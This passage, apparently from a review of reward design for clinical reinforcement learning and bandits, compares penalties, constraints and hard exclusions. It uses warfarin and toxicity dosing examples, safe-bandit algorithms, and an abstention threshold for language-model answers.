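Penalties also determine when a model should decline to answer. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing never hurts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, with 0 for "I don't know". A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

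$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering. Multiplying by $1-t$, which is positive, gives $p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$. Answering therefore pays exactly when $p > t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

This rule uses the same algebra as the one for referring patients in emergency triage, and both depend on a good estimate of $p$. At a threshold of 90%, a model that is 95% confident but right only 80% of the time will answer, and lose an average of 1 point per answer.

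The cautious action here is "I don't know", which earns 0. Suppose a model early in training is right 30% of the time and cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. With a penalty of 3, each answer has an expected reward of −1.8, so the model does better by never answering. If all eight of its attempts at a prompt are "I don't know", they earn the same reward, and a method that learns by comparing them learns nothing from that prompt. A penalty that would suit the finished model could therefore stop a weaker one from improving.

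### Exchange rates that nobody chose

A system can also act on an exchange rate that no designer wrote down, such as the cost ratios that Yamin and colleagues inferred from language models' triage decisions. Only the ratio between the two costs can be inferred, since doubling both would leave every decision the same.

When nobody stated a priority, the implied ratio varied widely between models, and within the same model depending on how long it was set to reason. Three of the stronger models caught 94% to 100% of clear emergencies but sent 12% to 28% of other patients to hospital unnecessarily. Skill at recognising emergencies explains little of the variation, since the models assigned a higher probability to a random emergency than to a random other case at least 95% of the time. Yamin and colleagues therefore attribute most of the differences in performance to the models' implicit preferences.

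By this measure, the models' default ratios favoured safety moderately to strongly, yet ChatGPT Health missed about half of the emergencies. Both can be true because the ratio is relative to a model's own probability estimates, which were poorly calibrated for most models. A model whose estimates are too low can miss many emergencies even with a cautious threshold, so the implied ratio alone does not show how safe a model is. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital review a modest number of its own cases, state the ratio it wants, and choose the threshold that gives the lowest total penalty on those cases.

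### Varying the weights

Choosing weights always requires judgement, and this applies just as much to the 0/−1 reward. Yamin and colleagues say that no single set of costs is right for everyone, since a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably differ. But some penalty tables are still better than others, and a designer can check that the penalties point the right way, count each harm once and agree roughly with the clinical record.

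*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends making sensitivity to the reward a primary analysis. Researchers would change the weights, retrain the learner or recompute its choices, and report where its policy changes. If small changes lead to a very different policy, Zhao argues, the study has found a problem with the reward specification rather than the best policy. Where people disagree about the trade-off, Zhao prefers showing the range of achievable outcomes to reporting one weighted total. Learning the weights from people's stated preferences still requires someone to decide whose preferences count. The paper is a narrative review and does not test these proposals.

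The warfarin patient can illustrate such an analysis. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a one-level underdose, $u$ for a two-level underdose, $o$ for a one-level overdose and $2o$ for a two-level overdose. For 100 patients like her, the total penalty is $25 + 20u$ for the low dose and $20 + 55o$ for the medium dose. The best dose is as follows.

| | $u = 2$ | $u = 4$ | $u = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $o = 0.5$ | Medium | Medium | Medium |
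| $o = 1$ | Low | Medium | Medium |
| $o = 2$ | Low | Low | Medium |

Vats's penalties correspond to the middle cell. When $u$ is 4, the medium dose stays best until a one-level overdose is about 1.5 times as bad as a one-level underdose. The pooled INR figures suggest that moderate overdosing is only about 0.4 to 0.6 times as harmful as underdosing. If that carries over to one-level dose errors, the medium dose is best for her at every value of $u$ in the table, even though Vats's penalties for one-level errors do not match the clinical record. For a patient whose main risk is bleeding, $o$ could be 2 or more, and the choice would then depend on how much worse a two-level underdose is.

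## Constraints and separate safety estimates in place of penalties

A designer who wants to keep toxicity below a certain level can set that level as a constraint instead of converting toxicity into lost reward. The learner then looks for the most beneficial dose that meets the constraint. This dose can differ from the one chosen under a penalty, and sometimes no size of penalty gives the same dose.

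### The same doses under a penalty and under a limit

Let $b(a)$ be the chance that dose $a$ helps a patient and $q(a)$ the chance that it causes a serious side effect. With a penalty, the learner maximises $b(a) - \lambda q(a)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on serious side effects. With a limit $\tau$, it maximises $b(a)$ among doses with $q(a) \le \tau$. The last three columns below give the penalised score for three values of $\lambda$.

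| Dose | Benefit | Toxicity | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| High | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

A toxicity limit of 0.25 rules out the high dose, and medium is the better of the other two. Under the penalty, medium beats high when $0.5 - 0.20\lambda > 0.7 - 0.45\lambda$, or $\lambda > 0.8$, and beats low when $0.5 - 0.20\lambda > 0.3 - 0.05\lambda$, or $\lambda < 1.33$. Setting $\lambda$ at 0.7 therefore gives everyone the high dose, which has nearly twice the permitted toxicity, and setting it at 1.4 gives everyone the low dose.

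If the toxicity of the high dose is 0.30 instead of 0.45, the high dose is still over the limit, so medium is still the best dose allowed. With the penalty, however, medium now scores higher than high only when $\lambda$ is above 2, and it still scores higher than low only when $\lambda$ is below 1.33, so no $\lambda$ makes medium the best choice. The high dose scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 1.6, and the low dose does when it is above. At exactly 1.6, these two tie at 0.22, and medium scores 0.18.

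A graph of benefit against toxicity shows why. The straight line from the low dose to the high dose passes through a benefit of 0.54 at a toxicity of 0.20, and the medium dose, with a benefit of 0.50, lies below it. The penalised score of any point on the line is a weighted average of the scores at the two ends, so the higher-scoring end scores at least as well as any point on the line and better than any point below it. In the original example, the line passed through 0.45, and the medium dose was above it.

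Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general point that, in training neural networks, a fixed penalty can reach only the trade-offs on the outer edge of the curve (its convex envelope), whereas a limit can reach every efficient one. This is a defect only if the designer treats 0.25 as a requirement. If she would accept one more side effect in exchange for 1.6 more patients helped, she is right to skip the medium dose.

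Even when a suitable $\lambda$ exists, it can be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest weights left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They also tried a method that adjusts the weight during training until the model meets the requirement. This method hit the 70% target with 15 of 20 step sizes and reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the fixed penalty that met the requirement most closely. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that worked, but each attempt takes a full training run, and in a dosing trial it would also take another group of patients.

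They also argue that a penalty makes it easier to relax a safety requirement without anyone noticing. In the original example, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 0.7 moves every patient to the high dose and could pass for routine tuning. Raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.45 has the same effect, but anyone reading the protocol can see the change.

### A limit on the average permits more

A limit on average toxicity is much weaker than the same limit applied to each patient. If the high dose has a toxicity of 0.30, it exceeds the per-patient limit, but a trial could still meet the average limit by giving it to 80% of patients and the low dose to the other 20%. Average toxicity would be $0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.25$, exactly the limit. The average benefit would be 0.62, against 0.50 if everyone got the medium dose, so a learner with the average limit would choose the mixture.

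Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, study both versions, and offer the relaxed one because the strict one often leads to overly cautious choices. In the relaxed version, the learner assigns a probability to each dose, and only the average toxicity under those probabilities has to meet the limit. Each patient in the example then has a 25% risk before the dose is drawn, and either a 30% or a 5% risk afterwards, depending on the dose.

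The relaxed version even lets a learner try a dose it knows nothing about. If the low dose has a known toxicity of 0.05, the learner can give the unknown dose to 21% of patients even if, at worst, it harms everyone who takes it, because $0.79 \times 0.05 + 0.21 \times 1$ is just under the limit of 0.25. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) explains that guarantees of zero violations often rest on similar assumptions, namely that the violation in any one round is bounded and that a known fallback meets the limit by a margin. The learner can then explore aggressively with some known probability, which is hard to accept when a violation could be a death.

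A penalty weight that adapts to past violations has the same weakness. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) adds such a weight to LinUCB. In the example with the high dose at 0.30, an adaptive weight would hover around 1.6, rising while patients get the high dose and falling while they get the low one. Average toxicity would settle near the limit, but nobody would get the medium dose. The violations also take time to stop, and the paper's bound on that time grows as $1/\text{slack}^4$, where the slack is the room a safe policy leaves below the limit. Halving the slack therefore multiplies the bound by 16.

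### How a bandit enforces a limit it has to learn

Nobody knows the toxicities at the start of a trial, so the learner must respect the limit while finding out which doses meet it. The strict algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues extends LinUCB with a second estimate. For each patient, it works as follows.

1. It estimates the benefit and the toxicity of each dose separately, with two regressions.
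2. It adds a margin for uncertainty to each toxicity estimate and discards every dose whose total exceeds the limit.
3. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated benefit of each remaining dose and gives the dose with the highest total.
4. It observes both the benefit and the toxicity, and updates both estimates.

The learner is therefore more likely to choose a dose if its benefit is uncertain, but less likely if its toxicity is uncertain. It also needs, from the start, one dose known to be safe, since it could otherwise break the limit with the first patient.

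This procedure cannot work if the doses are unrelated, as Pacchiano and colleagues point out. In the basic form of LinUCB, each dose has its own weights, so giving the low dose reveals nothing about the medium one. The margin on the medium dose never shrinks, and the learner can never try it. To link the doses, Pacchiano and colleagues assume that toxicity is linear in the action's features. They also assume that the learner can choose any point between the safe action and another one, so it can approach a promising action gradually. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021) applies a similar idea to several drugs, each with a known safe low dose. Its algorithms gradually raise the doses, within the levels they have established as safe, until they can tell which drug works best.

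Even with a link, learning can be slow. Suppose doctors know that the medium dose is exactly four times as toxic as the low one, but don't know that the true toxicities are 0.20 and 0.05. If the limit is 0.25 and they use a 95% upper bound, the medium dose would typically pass only after about 820 patients had taken the low one. An intermediate dose with a toxicity of 0.15 would pass after about 115. Side effects are more common at that dose, so each patient who takes it provides more information, and the medium dose would pass after about 330 patients in all. Even 330 is far more than a typical phase I trial enrols.

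*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a method that takes this kind of step deliberately. It picks the action that would reduce uncertainty the most from among those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the permitted set.

Learning is slowest when the known safe dose is itself close to the limit, because the learner has little room to experiment. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there are problems on which regret is at least a constant times

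$$\frac{1 - r_0}{(\tau - c_0)^2},$$

where $r_0$ and $c_0$ are the expected reward and toxicity of the safe dose and the best conceivable reward is 1. Halving the distance to the limit quadruples this amount.

### What earlier safe bandits guarantee

Some earlier methods set a minimum on reward instead of a limit on harm. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new web pages but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. Their algorithm builds up a budget by using the current page, and tries another only when the worst plausible result would leave total expected revenue above 90% of what the current page would have earned.

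In warfarin dosing, the default could be 35 mg a week and the reward 1 for each correct dose. The first nine patients would get 35 mg. The tenth could get a different dose, because even one that was certain to be wrong would leave the expected total at 90% of the default's. The guarantee therefore protects the group's total but not the tenth patient. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to learners that use context and proves that the extra regret from being careful stays below a constant, however long the learner runs.

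Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, set a fixed minimum expected reward that applies to each round separately. With high probability, every arm their learner chooses exceeds this minimum. The learner starts from one arm known to be safe, and its regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\log T$ over $T$ rounds.

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, limit a quantity separate from the reward, which could be toxicity. Their learner begins with random actions from a small set that is safe under every parameter value the assumptions allow. It then takes only actions that are safe for every value still plausible given the data. With high probability no action breaks the limit, but this restriction can increase regret considerably. Regret grows like $T^{2/3}$ in general, and like $\sqrt{T}$ if the best safe action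 is known to lie a certain distance below the limit. Ignoring constants, regret over 10,000 rounds is about 460 in the general case and 100 in the second.

*Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents SEEDA, a method designed specifically for dose-finding. It aims to help as many trial patients as possible while keeping average toxicity below a limit with high probability. A curve with a single unknown parameter links the toxicities of all the doses. Shen and colleagues prove that the expected number of patients given unsafe doses has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the trial.

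SEEDA still gives some patients doses that are too toxic. It gives every dose once at the start, including the most toxic. It also lowers its toxicity predictions to allow for uncertainty, so a dose stays available until there is good evidence against it. In one set of simulated trials with a toxicity limit of 0.35, about 17% of patients got a dose above the limit, compared with 45% under a standard bandit method that ignored toxicity when choosing doses. Each of these trials had 900 patients, and a ceiling that doesn't grow with the number of patients is less reassuring in a small trial.

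### Limits on the outcome, not its average

All these methods limit an expected value. But a dose whose average effect is acceptable may still push some patients far past the limit, especially if higher doses also have less predictable effects. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the outcome that actually occurs, which they call the realised cost. The learner can choose any dose $a$ from 0 to 1, and the cost for a patient with features $x$ is

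$$C = g(a)\,\big(c(x) + \xi\big).$$

Here $g$ is a known curve that rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at the full dose, $c(x)$ is the patient's average cost at the full dose, and $\xi$ is random noise. A higher dose raises both the average cost and its spread. To keep $C$ below $\tau$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough that

$$g(a)\left(c(x) + \kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau,$$

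where $\kappa$ is a bound on the size of the noise.

Suppose $c(x)$ is 0.6, $\kappa$ is 0.3, the limit is 0.5 and the designer accepts a 5% chance of exceeding it. The rule allows $g(a)$ to go up to about 0.37. A limit on expected cost would allow 0.83, but with symmetric noise the patient would then exceed the limit half the time. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.3, the stricter rule is more cautious than necessary. The patient would exceed the limit only 0.7% of the time, and $g(a)$ could rise to 0.46 while keeping the chance to 5%. The rule loses the benefit of this higher $g(a)$ because it must also hold for other kinds of noise.

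The learner doesn't know $c(x)$, so it uses the highest value plausible given the data. It must know the curve $g$, the noise bound, and bounds on the patients' features and the unknown weights. It then chooses doses within the truly permitted range with high probability, and its regret grows in proportion to $d\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features. Dragazis and Pacchiano measure regret against a policy that knows everything but obeys the same limit, so the figure leaves out any benefit lost because of the limit itself. The tolerance applies to each patient separately, so at $\delta = 1\%$ a clinic with 5,000 patients could expect up to about 50 violations.

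Unlike the strict algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, this one needs no known safe dose other than zero, which always has zero cost in the model. That assumption is reasonable for the side effects of a cancer drug but not for warfarin, because a patient who gets no warfarin is left unprotected against clots.

In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the new algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds. A method that limited only the expected cost exceeded it in 24% of rounds at the strictest limit and 13% at the loosest. Dragazis and Pacchiano concede that a direct comparison isn't entirely appropriate, because the other method wasn't designed to control individual outcomes. The violation rates don't measure how much the stricter rule reduced the benefit.

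Their real data came from batteries, with the current as the dose, the change in voltage as the benefit and the temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to about half the data and treated it as the truth when testing on the rest, so they could not check whether a linear model suits batteries. They leave clinical tests to future work.

The distinction between expected and realised cost matters only for outcomes that come in degrees. A dose-limiting toxicity either happens or doesn't, so keeping the realised outcome within bounds with probability $1-\delta$ means capping the chance of toxicity at $\delta$, which is an ordinary limit on expected toxicity. INR does come in degrees, so a group of patients can average 2.5 while a few of them are at 9.

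### Where limits work badly

A limit needs a threshold, and small differences near it can have large effects. If the medium dose had a toxicity of 0.26 instead of 0.20, a limit of 0.25 would forbid it, and every patient would drop to the low dose and lose 0.2 of benefit to avoid an excess of 0.01. With a penalty, that 0.01 of toxicity would change the score by only $0.01\lambda$. The threshold may also be more precise than the knowledge behind it, as the wide range of targets in phase I trials suggests.

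Limits may rule out every dose. For a frail patient, every dose might exceed the limit, and if bleeding and clotting have separate limits, there might be no warfarin dose that meets both. A penalty still ranks the options in such cases, but a limit needs a fallback, such as referring the patient to a doctor. Failing to find a permitted dose can still be informative. Ramirez and colleagues note that when an adaptive penalty weight never stops growing, it often means that nothing can satisfy the constraint.

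A limit also does not distinguish between levels of harm below it. In the simulated trials by Shen and colleagues, two permitted doses each helped 60% of patients, but one was toxic for 15% and the other for 20%. SEEDA recommended the less toxic dose in 47.2% of trials and the more toxic one in 47.4%. A second version, based on the assumption that benefit rises with the dose and then levels off, recommended the less toxic dose in 86.6% of trials. Any small penalty on toxicity within the limit would also favour the less toxic dose.

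### Hard exclusions

Some options should never be available to certain patients, such as a drug to which they are severely allergic. Zhao argues that designers should not express hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because a learner can then break an exclusion in exchange for other rewards. This danger is clearest in treatment over many days. If a learner receives 1 for each day in the target range and loses 10 for breaking an exclusion, breaking it increases total reward whenever doing so gains more than ten extra days in range.

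With a single decision, a large enough penalty makes the forbidden drug the worst option. If all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, any penalty above 1 is enough. But a bandit learner discovers the penalty only by giving someone the drug, and until then an exploration bonus may lead it to choose the drug. A linear model may also lower the drug's predicted reward for similar patients who could take it safely. Removing the drug from the available arms for allergic patients avoids both problems, because the learner no longer has to learn from penalties that the drug is forbidden.

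Unlike an exclusion of this kind, a limit on expected toxicity still tolerates some violations. Zhao warns that limits on expected cost may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and that clinical systems may also need safeguards on individual actions, as well as clinicians with the authority to overrule the system.

### When a penalty is the better tool

Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for soft preferences, for quantities with no clear threshold, and for problems where safety is one objective among several. Most of the warfarin problem fits this description, because reducing the risk of bleeding usually increases the risk of clotting. If the reward counted only clots prevented, a limit on bleeding would push the learner towards the largest dose that met the limit. If the designer wants the least total harm, the right objective is a weighted sum of the two risks, which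 a penalty table provides.

Separate estimates of benefit and harm are useful even without a limit on harm. The designer can change the weight later, as in Elkan's approach, and a rare, heavily penalised bleed doesn't add noise to the estimate of benefit. But separate estimates don't limit harm by themselves. The two-sampler design of Kanrar and colleagues combines its separate estimates with a fixed weight, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm. Escalation with overdose control does set a limit, because it caps the estimated chance of an overdose.

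A designer can also combine all three tools for one patient. A clinic could remove the drugs she must not take, limit the chance that her INR goes above 5, and choose among the remaining doses with a penalty that weighs moderate bleeding risk against the risk of a clot.
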